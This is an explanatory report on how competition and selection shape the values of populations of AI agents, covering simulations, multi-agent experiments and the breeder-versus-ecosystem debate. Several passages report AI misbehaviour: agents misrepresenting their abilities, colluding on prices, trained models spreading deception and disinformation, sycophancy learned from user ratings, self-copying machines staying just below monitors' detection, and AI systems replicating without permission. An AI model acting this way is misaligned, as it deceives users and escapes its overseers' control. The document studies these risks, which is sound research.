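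With suitable thresholds, a pragmatic farm is never less fit than a selfish one, whatever the mix of the two in the population. Chassang proves that every farm is then pragmatic at least half the time, if switches between the two types are rare and equally likely in either direction. For ten farms with the thresholds above, his formula puts that share of time at about 99 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for ordinary norm enforcers who give the same half.

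This is a version of reinvesting now and giving later, except that the timing of the giving depends on the state of the population. Humans get nothing while they wait. When pragmatic farms make up less than 50 percent of the population, they do only as well as selfish farms, so only luck or mutation can bring them back to a majority. The theory also assumes that a farm keeps its intention to give through long periods when it never acts on it.

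### The simulation

OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every farm's decisions. Each run began with 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and 40 farms closed in every round. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each starting constitution.

The farms also had to learn which seeds grew well. Each round, they chose between two colours of seed, and they could remember the yields only by writing them into their constitutions. At the end of the round, the language model revised each farm's constitution based on its latest results, keeping at most ten principles. Before each revision, there was a one-in-four chance that the model would rewrite one randomly chosen principle from scratch.

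The altruist constitution required farms to return at least half their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution added a requirement to reject partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers also had to reject partners who weren't selective about their own partners, or who didn't demand the same selectivity from others.

Pragmatic enforcers had all these rules but gave only 30 percent if their partner made no commitment to sharing. They also learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If it was below 40 percent, they required only that a partner give something. This version is milder than the theoretical one, in which outnumbered farms give nothing, and it doesn't require farms to know how many others share their constitution.

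| Starting constitution | Share given to humans | Beer to humans | Beer to expansion | Total beer | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 14,645 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 12,376 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 9,562 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 8,828 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share of their beer than ordinary enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total. Nearly a quarter of their trades failed, so they brewed 17 percent less. Pragmatic enforcers completed about as few trades as norm enforcers but gave humans about a quarter more beer than either group. The best constitution delivered about half of the roughly 8,500 units that humans would have received if the altruists had kept their original promise.

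Giving declined under all four constitutions, so the averages in the table largely reflect how long generosity lasted. Pragmatic farms gave more than the others throughout. In the last twenty rounds, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers gave only about 6 percent.

Few constitutions became purely selfish. Most still mentioned humans, but the commitment became weaker or more conditional, or was replaced by notes about seeds and growth. Many farms also kept refusing trades after they had mostly stopped giving. By then, the refusals reduced output and protected very little for humans.

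Chassang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and the four constitutions ranked in the same order. In these runs, farms completed 84 to 86 percent of trades under every constitution, including the altruist one, which contained no reason to refuse anyone. The number of failed trades may therefore depend as much on how well a model follows its constitution as on the rules themselves. In two sets of single runs with gpt-5-mini, pragmatic enforcers again gave the most, but norm enforcers did worse than ordinary enforcers in one set.

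### Forgetting and competition

Chassang chose very high rates of replacement and mutation to make the simulation cheaper. A random rewrite could affect any of ten slots, so the principle about giving to humans had a 2.5 percent chance of being rewritten each round. At that rate, the original principle would survive all 100 rounds in only 8 percent of lines, even without competition. Random rewrites could therefore account for much of the decline. A version that chose at random which farms would expand, like the control in the trading experiment with twenty agents, would help separate the effect of rewrites from that of competition.

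The constitutions also differ in how many principles mention giving to humans, with one in the altruist version, two in the enforcer and norm-enforcer versions, and three in the pragmatic version. After 50 rounds of random rewriting alone, at least one of these principles would survive in about 28 percent of lines that started with one, 49 percent that started with two, and 64 percent that started with three. A surviving mention might lead the language model to restore the others when it revised the constitution, so repetition could explain some of the pragmatic enforcers' success. Testing an altruist constitution that states its promise three times would show how much repetition matters.

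In practice, owners can copy a constitution exactly and restore it from a backup, so mutation could be far rarer than in the simulation. But agents that learn as they work still change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 45 percent after it accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that agents quickly abandoned constraints from their training when they gained by breaking them, and that this behaviour spread from agent to agent.

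Many farms may also mutate at once. If they run on the same language model, one update could change a third of them, which is the largest invasion that norm enforcers who give half their beer can withstand. Chassang acknowledges that agents can discipline each other only if production stays decentralised. He argues that it could stay decentralised even if a few companies supplied the underlying models, since many separate agents could use them. But if a single update could change all those agents, they would not be separate in the way his formula assumes.

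### A norm that helps outsiders

Competition between groups can preserve a norm that helps the group, such as handwashing, but it works against the norm of sending beer to humans, because the farms get nothing in return.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of farms, each trading only within itself. One group gives half its beer to humans and enforces this norm, while the other gives nothing. If 40 percent of farms close each round and new farms join each group in proportion to its investment, the generous group shrinks from half of all farms to about 8 percent in ten rounds, even though no farm ever breaks the norm.

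Norm enforcement in the farming game works only because generous and selfish farms need each other as trading partners. A selfish farm in a generous majority can't find enough other selfish farms to trade with. If it could move to a separate market of selfish farms, the generous farms' refusal to trade would no longer hurt it.

Humans could change the result by offering something in return. For example, if they owned the land, they could assign more of it to farms that give. The extra land would have to multiply a generous farm's growth by 1/(1 − *s*) to cancel the disadvantage of giving. A farm that gives a tenth would need 11 percent more growth, and one that gives half would need double the growth. Giving would then benefit the farm, as a costly signal does, and humans would have to keep enough control over the land to continue rewarding it.

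### What partners can see

Norm enforcers need to know what is in a partner's constitution. Chassang notes that Anthropic, for example, publishes details of the constitution for its model Claude, but that outsiders would find it harder to check whether the model follows it in every decision. Suppose a farm promises to give a share *s*, secretly gives nothing, and loses a fraction *q* of its trades because partners find out. Its fitness is 1 − *q* and an honest farm's is 1 − *s*, so the cheat is fitter whenever *q* is less than *s*. If the norm requires farms to give half their beer, partners must catch a cheat in more than half of its trades to make it less fit than an honest farm.

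Smaller departures are harder to stop. Enforcers in the simulation promised to give at least 50 percent but accepted partners who promised 40. A farm that gave 40 percent of its beer could invest 60 percent instead of 50, a fifth more, without giving enforcers a reason to refuse it.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) analyses this kind of small deviation in a model of machines that copy themselves. Human-owned firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity to give them. Each machine's software contains a number *h*. With enough power, the machine makes *h* copies of itself and then uses its remaining capacity to make goods for people. The best machine for people has *h* = 1, because it replaces itself once and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods for them.

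If buyers can read the software exactly, the market can set a price of zero on machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then earn nothing from the extra copies, so they give these machines less electricity, and the machines die out. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can be stable with these prices. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, machines with a higher *h* receive as much electricity as the others and spread. In the only stable outcome, machines then produce only more machines, and people consume nothing.

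The most striking result is that if buyers see a slightly inaccurate reading of how many copies a machine has made, the only stable outcome is again zero human consumption, however small the error. Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 of a copy in either direction, with errors following a triangular distribution that makes small ones more likely than large ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies then gives a suspicious reading only 0.5 percent of the time. Even if firms destroy all its copies each time, its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, per generation. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious reading 12.5 percent of the time, and its line dies out. Better monitoring reduces how much a machine can deviate safely, but a small enough deviation always lets its line grow.

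This depends on the chance of detection starting at zero and rising slowly. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would give a suspicious reading 5 percent of the time, and firms could eliminate its line by destroying its copies each time. Firms could also keep records for each line of machines rather than rely on single readings. With the triangular errors, the average of about 70 readings would usually reveal an excess of 1 percent. The theorem also shows where the economy can settle, but not how quickly it would get there.

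Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests other changes to the model. Rising costs could make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and humans could offer machines better contracts as well as destroying the deviant ones they detect. Machines might also expand at each other's expense rather than humans'.

Humans have more power in this model than in the farming game, where they only receive beer. They own the firms and can cut off electricity to any machine they recognise as harmful. But a machine that makes 1.01 copies usually looks normal to them, so they keep it running.

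## Other experiments with populations of artificial agents

In Chassang's economy, selection acted directly on generosity, because beer that went to humans couldn't be used for expansion. A trait that neither earns nor costs money can also disappear if it tends to occur with another trait that costs money.

### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues found this in their market of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. They ran the market ten times under each of two sets of prices. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. Under the first set of prices, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. Under the second, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit for every token (a short word or part of a word) they wrote. The neutral version had no prices and replaced agents at random.

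| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents had to multiply five-digit numbers, and those that wrote out their working were more likely to answer correctly. But when tokens cost money, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The most profitable survivors tended to write less, and the bankrupt agent's replacement inherited a rewritten version of one of their prompts. By the last rounds, prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

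Across 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral version, at 0.78, so it came from the underlying language model and not from the market.

Where tokens cost money, accuracy took resources and earned nothing, much like the composer's music. It mostly disappeared within 25 rounds, although no agent knew about the charge. But accuracy would be useful to a real customer, and nothing in the experiment showed that the agents cared about it for its own sake.

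A correlation can also preserve a costly trait. Suppose traders that love music also tend to read contracts carefully. If we measure both traits in standard deviations and successors inherit them fully, the average love of music changes each generation by roughly

*b*ₘ + *r* × *b*ₖ,

where *b*ₘ is the direct effect of music on fitness, *b*ₖ is the direct effect of careful reading, and *r* is the correlation between the traits. If music has an effect of −0.05 and careful reading +0.2, a correlation of 0.5 makes the love of music grow by 0.05 a generation, despite its cost. With a correlation below 0.25, it declines. The protection also ends if a variant appears that reads carefully and doesn't compose, and one added line in a prompt might be enough to produce it.

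In the neutral version, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, which shows why such experiments need a control. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, but the language model may also tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If so, about half of the improvement in the market with fines would have happened anyway, and the charge for tokens did more harm than the fall from 37 to 10 percent suggests. A bias in rewriting could also preserve a useless habit by repeatedly reintroducing it, as the apprentice potters did with decoration.

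### Donors and advertisers

An earlier experiment tested generosity instead of accuracy. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired agents at random. In each round, one agent in each pair could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. The better-performing half of the agents then survived into the next generation. New agents wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors.

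A donor that gives away 5 of its 10 units has 5 left, while its partner has 20. Since only the top half survive, giving is a disadvantage unless other agents repay it. Donors received information about each recipient's reputation, so they could repay agents that had given. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those running on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend among those running on Gemini 1.5.

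Vallinder and Hughes told agents to finish with as many units as possible and warned them that only the best half would survive. The agents' generosity could therefore have been purely instrumental. The experiment also had no neutral version, so they couldn't rule out that the models' habits in writing new strategies, rather than selection, had caused the changes.

Later researchers have looked more at harmful behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. In another experiment, by Yingtao Tian, two sellers guided by a separate language model learned to keep prices high together.

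El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over audiences in three simulated contests. In the marketing contest, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9 percent, disinformation by 22.3 percent and populist rhetoric by 12.5 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. These are relative increases, so if one post in a hundred had contained disinformation before training, nearly three in a hundred would afterwards. Deception and disinformation appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

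Carlsmith expects scruples such as honesty to put good agents at a disadvantage, and these results fit that expectation. But audiences may have liked the vividness of the messages rather than their falsehoods. Vivid messages happened to contain more falsehoods, just as short answers contained more errors. Researchers could test this by showing audiences equally vivid true and false versions of the same message. If audiences liked the true versions as much, training could reward vividness without eroding honesty.

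### Which moral dispositions survive

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) put four dispositions into direct competition. Eight agents, two with each disposition, lived as hunter-gatherers who could collect plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have offspring. Universal agents helped everyone and never robbed or fought, even when others exploited them. Reciprocal agents helped those who treated them well, kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody, including their own young. Offspring inherited their parent's disposition unchanged.

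The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden from others | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

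When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents benefited from universal agents' help and put the surplus into their own families. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself. In the harsher settings, agents needed hunting partners, and kin-focused agents found few. Selfish agents did badly partly because they saw each other as rivals and attacked first.

Universal agents may have benefited from refusing to fight back. Zhou and colleagues argue that agents spend time judging whom to trust and sometimes get it wrong. A universal agent never does anything that others could mistake for hostility, so it quickly gains a stable reputation. This would explain why the universal type survived every run in which agents couldn't see each other's types. It also resembles Frank's account of honesty and pride, in which a sincere disposition brings better treatment from others.

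Luck could explain much of the ranking, because each type started with only two agents. An average of 1.7 types survived per run, so if all four had been equally likely to survive, each would have lasted in 8.5 of the 20 runs on average. Any given type would then have done as badly as the selfish one about 3 percent of the time. Luck probably does not explain the selfish type's poor record, but it could explain the small differences among the other three.

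Helping others benefited agents in this world, because groups hunted better than individuals. None of the four types held a value that brought it no benefit, such as carving figures that nobody wanted. The prompts assigned each agent a type and told it to stay faithful to that type, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would abandon a value that was ruining it.

### Role models and tradition

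Values can also spread when agents learn from one another. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, placed seven followers in a simulated tribe with a respected elder, Yuri, who shared food and formed alliances. At the end of each day, for 30 days, the followers read a report of what everyone had done and revised how much they valued four kinds of action. Their score, which could range from −4 to 4, was the value they put on alliances and sharing minus the value they put on exploiting resources and robbery.

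The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The table compares average scores in the first five days with those in the last five.

| Condition | Cooperative followers | Selfish followers |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri's acts succeed | 0.26 to 0.90 | −0.16 to 0.88 |
| Yuri's acts fail | −0.62 to 0.73 | −0.65 to −0.60 |
| Yuri succeeds through gifts others lack | −0.59 to 0.63 | −0.71 to −0.21 |
| No daily reflection on Yuri | −0.62 to 0.68 | −0.61 to −0.06 |

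The selfish followers became cooperative when cooperation worked for Yuri but hardly changed when it failed. The cooperative followers moved towards his values in both cases. Their scores rose only marginally in a tribe without a role model, so his example seems to have influenced them even when it brought him no success. This roughly fits Henrich's theory of credibility-enhancing displays, but only for followers who already leaned towards Yuri's values. The comparison is rough because followers' scores started much higher in the first condition than in the others, and each experiment had only three runs.

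Liao and colleagues also ask whether followers will adopt an inefficient practice because a high-status role model endorses it, but none of their experiments tests this. Yuri's failed acts come closest, but sharing food is normally useful, unlike burning part of the harvest. No follower was eliminated or copied, so the results concern how agents acquire a value, not whether competition would later remove it.

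*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied respect for tradition, a value closer to ritual. In its simulation, 25 agents worked in three factories, and each needed about one unit of resources a day to stay alive. They could also give each other resources, attack each other or add new members. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of ten basic human values, usually in every agent at once.

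Strengthening tradition raised the community's cooperation score from 0.9 to 1.0 and its economic equality score from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is complete equality. It also slightly slowed population growth. Weakening tradition produced a brief population boom. The researchers estimated that a stable community could lose 19 members before it was likely to collapse. That number rose to about 21 when they weakened tradition and fell to about 5 when they weakened benevolence.

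Tradition thus made these communities fairer but smaller and, by this estimate, slightly more fragile. The communities didn't compete for land or members, and if they had, greater equality might not have made up for slower growth. The experiment also tested only an attitude to custom, since none of the agents' available actions was a ritual.

### Silly rules

Most societies have rules about food, dress or greetings that seem to have no practical purpose. Researchers call these silly rules. An experiment with one such rule is the closest parallel to ritual among artificial agents. The agents in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of their world and learned by trial and error.

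Eight agents at a time looked for berries of many colours. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. Because of the delay, agents left to themselves never learned what had poisoned them.

Agents could also punish each other by firing a beam, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the punisher. In one version of the game, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour that only others could see, and anyone who hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The agents first learned to punish marked agents, and then learned to avoid the poisonous berry so that they wouldn't be punished.

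A further version added a silly rule, under which eating a certain harmless berry also marked an agent. Agents in this version learned to avoid the poisonous berry more quickly and spent less time poisoned. The extra offences early in training gave them more practice at punishing, and better punishment made the useful rule easier to learn. Practice under one rule helped with the other because hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it ate, whereas agents have to learn separately which berries to avoid. Across separate populations, those that punished more early in training also tended to spend less time poisoned later.

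Enforcing the silly rule also lost the group points. Each justified punishment took 35 points from one agent and gave 15 to another, a net loss of 20. A poisoned agent lost 3 points on every berry it ate, so a punishment benefited the group only if it led agents to eat at least seven fewer berries while poisoned. Groups with the silly rule earned more in total than groups with only the useful rule, but only in the middle of training. Once agents could enforce the useful rule well, the extra practice helped less. In a real society, that practice might stay valuable for longer if newcomers who had to learn kept arriving.

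In an earlier model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, silly rules have a different use. They help newcomers to a group judge whether enough of its members are willing to punish offenders. A newcomer who sees people scold a man for wearing the wrong hat learns something about how they would treat a thief, even if no one has been robbed.

The published version of the berry experiment, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise concludes that apparently pointless rules can indirectly help a group. But the agents avoided the harmless berry because others punished them for eating it, not because they valued the rule for its own sake. The game also rewarded the punishers, which removes the free-rider problem that Henrich and Boyd described. The researchers chose the rules, so the experiment doesn't show that a group would invent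 a silly rule or keep it.

Practice in enforcement also doesn't help any particular rule survive. A ban on any other harmless berry would have taught the same skill, and a training exercise that forbade nothing might have too. A group that switched to a less burdensome exercise would get the benefit without the rule, much as the imaginary villagers replaced their ritual with a background check.

### Notes that nobody could read

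In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents produced a culture without being told to. Twenty agents, all running on the same language model, moved around a grid where food was scarce. Each lived for at most 100 steps and could have offspring, which inherited its personality traits with random changes. Agents could also leave notes on the grid for others to read and edit. The researchers ran each condition five times, stopping each run after 3,000 steps or when all the agents had died.

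The agents soon wrote greetings, food maps and plans for sharing energy. Late in one run, they also wrote rival manifestos about obedience and freedom. New notes often built on earlier ones. Most were useful or meant to be, but a few resemble the composer's music. One agent wrote "I will not be forgotten", and another used its last moments to write a farewell.

| Condition | Average length of run, in steps | Notes per agent |
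|---|---|---|
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Physical rules only | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Notes that nobody could read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and had hardly any offspring. Their populations barely outlasted the founders' maximum lifespan. Writing used no energy in this condition, but an agent could do only one thing per step, so each note took the place of a move towards food. These populations died out because their creativity took up so much time. They had no uncreative rivals, so selection didn't remove it.

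When nobody could read the notes, agents kept writing them, and their populations lasted longest. The researchers think these populations lasted longer because the agents had less information to process. Useless writing can therefore continue for many generations in a world where agents starve. But the agents may have expected someone to read the notes, in which case they weren't writing them for their own sake.

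The habit of writing notes could also have lasted because the general tendency to write came largely from the language model all the agents shared. Offspring inherited traits such as openness and conscientiousness, and mutation could alter these traits but not the model. Selection had little variation in writing to act on, so the habit's survival is weak evidence of what would happen if some agents ran on a model that never wrote notes.

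The researchers also tried making each note use 10 units of energy, a fifth of what a founder started with. Agents still wrote notes, and about 1 percent of them were highly original, compared with 0.2 percent under minimal guidance. But these notes could still help others find food or partners, so a better test of a costly value would have been to make agents use energy on notes that nobody could read.

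### What the experiments could detect

To show whether competition removes or preserves a costly value, an experiment needs agents that pass the value on, rivals that lack it, and a control run in which only chance decides which agents leave successors. The value should also give its holders no benefit.

| Experiment | What successors inherited | Neutral comparison | Closest thing to a costly value |
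|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | Rewritten prompts | Yes | Accuracy that earned nothing |
| Donor game | Advice from survivors | No | Gifts that others could repay |
| Contests for audiences | Training changed the model, without successors | Not applicable | Honesty |
| Hunter-gatherers | Moral type, unchanged | No | Refusal to rob or fight |
| Tribe with a role model | Agents revised their values, without successors | Not applicable | Copying an elder whose acts failed |
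| Factory community | Prompts usually gave everyone the same value | Not applicable | Tradition |
| Berry game | Agents learned, without successors | Not applicable | Avoiding a harmless berry |
| *TerraLingua* | Personality traits, with mutation | No | Notes that nobody could read |

Only the arithmetic market combined inheritance, a neutral comparison and a trait that cost money without earning any. However, that trait was accuracy, which real customers want. Farms in Chassang's simulation gave beer away, but the simulation had no neutral comparison.

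A small change to the arithmetic market would make a better test. Half of the founding prompts could include a love of poetry and an instruction to end every answer with a couplet, which would use about 20 tokens and earn nothing. The neutral version would show how often couplets disappear through luck or careless rewriting. To check that the couplets weren't just a misguided attempt to please customers, the researchers could tell some agents that nobody would read them and see whether those agents kept writing them.

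The test would need more than ten runs. If rewriting neither added nor removed couplets, they would eventually disappear by chance from about half of the neutral runs with twenty agents. If the charge for tokens raised that share to 80 percent, researchers would need about forty runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

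## How AI systems now in use are selected

The experimenters in the arithmetic market decided in advance how agents would succeed, fail and reproduce. Nobody has that much control over commercial AI systems. A developer such as OpenAI or Google trains many versions of a model and releases a few of them. Businesses then choose a model and write prompts for it, consumers pick the assistant they like best, and governments buy some systems and restrict others. These groups want different things, so one may buy a system for a trait that another would pay to remove.

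Researchers disagree about whether the way AI systems are selected resembles the natural selection that made animals selfish. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it does, because companies and armies will favour systems that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power. Altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as between relatives or between animals that can repay each other, and he doesn't expect advanced AI systems and humans to meet them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that selection by people who know what they want can reduce selfishness, as it did in dogs.

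### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) sets out the distinction at the centre of the debate, between breeder selection and ecosystem selection. In breeder selection, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In ecosystem selection, systems reproduce in an open environment that nobody directs, and those that reproduce fastest become common.

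Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved among these programs without anyone designing them, followed by parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because people chose the problems that determine which agents have descendants.

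A breeder can keep a useless trait because he likes it. Boudry and Friederich point out that cocker spaniels have floppy ears and fluffy fur because people find them cute. The ears would do little for a dog living in the wild. Similarly, a Tierra program that carried a few lines of verse would take longer to copy itself and gain nothing.

Suppose an owner runs twenty trading agents, half of which also compose music. The composers return 9 percent a year and the others return 10. Every year she replaces her five least favourite agents with copies of her five favourites. If she ranks them by profit alone, the composers disappear within two years. If she enjoys the music enough to count it as two extra percentage points of return, the other agents disappear instead.

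The owner still bears the cost of the music, so its survival now depends on how she fares against other owners.

A breeder can also select only for traits he can observe. The owner hears the agent's music but can't tell whether the agent cares about it. If a variant produced equally pleasing tunes in half the time without caring about them, she would probably prefer it. So breeding, like punishment, protects conduct more reliably than the value behind it.

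Even conduct may be hard to judge. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems whose reproduction depends on human help. Selection favours behaviour that benefits humans only if people direct their help at the systems that behave this way, with at least a minimum accuracy. In a simpler example, composing reduces the number of copies an agent leaves by 10 percent, and the owner makes 50 percent more copies of any agent she believes composes. Composers then gain ground only if she judges agents correctly more than 63 percent of the time. If she controls only half of the copying, the bonus falls to 25 percent and she must be right 74 percent of the time. With a bonus below 11 percent, composers lose ground even if she judges every agent correctly.

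### How far the comparison with dogs goes

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. A domesticated system can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may select the most lethal AI. But most of those selecting AI today want it to be helpful and obedient. Heylighen likewise expects AI to be submissive, because developers select it for usefulness. He worries more that it will flatter people with unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

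Müller and his co-authors think that the comparison with domesticated animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding animals for softer fur or sweeter milk did not make them better at escaping their breeders. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction also favours whatever evades it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

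Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that writes code and rents servers has many more ways to escape control, whether or not it wants anything.

The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), so Müller and colleagues think the many people who do so are more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry answers that medieval crops and most dog breeds also came from thousands of people with different tastes, and that such variety makes AI systems less likely to all evolve in the same direction.

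Boudry's point is encouraging for costly values. If one developer in fifty loves verse, some models may keep writing it even if the other forty-nine remove the habit, but only if that developer can afford to keep it. Müller and colleagues add that later selectors can undo the first one's work, for example if a company breeds a model for docility and a social media platform then favours versions that hold people's attention. Boudry insists that this is still breeding, because people choose the goal. The distinction hardly matters for a costly value, because an owner who looks only at profit will remove music that doesn't sell as surely as competition in an ecosystem would.

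Boudry published a shorter version of his argument in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle. They argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and their tests may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. The reply also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

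In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can do harm too, as when opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more coal. He also points out that dog breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

Müller and colleagues have the better argument about testing. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tries it on 10,000 has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing a failure. If a million copies then do one task a day each, about ten will fail every day. Missing such a flaw is a much bigger mistake than a breeder overlooking one dangerous puppy.

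Boudry also argues that current models don't deceive in the biological sense, because their spread doesn't depend on whether they fool anyone. This is doubtful where developers train models on users' ratings. If users prefer comforting falsehoods, training will make such answers more common, even if the model has no desires. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes a related danger when an AI system's reproduction depends on human judgement rather than objective criteria. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to preserve useless traits. An owner who judges agents by taste can protect the composer, but an agent may learn to manipulate her taste. Profits are harder to manipulate, but an owner who judges by them gives the composer no credit for its music.

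Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) reject the emphasis on selfishness in the title of their paper, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list the paper among the warnings that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market became useless at arithmetic without pursuing any interest of their own. The plain trader only has to spend less than the composer to displace it, so it doesn't have to be selfish either.

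### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, became popular partly for its warm manner. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, found that it now flattered people excessively, and withdrew the update within days. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blamed a new training signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had helped make the model flattering by rewarding answers that pleased them.

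When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and that requests for its warmth had influenced later models. The figure understates demand, because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1 percent is still hundreds of thousands of users.

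The GPT-4o case shows that users can keep a model in use for longer and persuade its developer to give its successors a similar manner. That manner could be passed on without any copy of GPT-4o surviving. Boudry and Friederich note that such borrowing between lines of descent makes AI development less like ordinary Darwinian evolution, in which traits pass mainly from parents to offspring.

The GPT-4o case is weak evidence that a costly value can survive, because warmth attracts subscribers. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o cared about being warm. OpenAI kept the warmth many customers wanted but dropped the model that had provided it, so users who loved that particular model lost it. The imaginary villagers similarly kept a test of commitment but dropped the ritual.

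### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. The limits were Anthropic's policy, whatever Claude valued, and keeping them put the company's government business at risk.

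Courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

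Later that month Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

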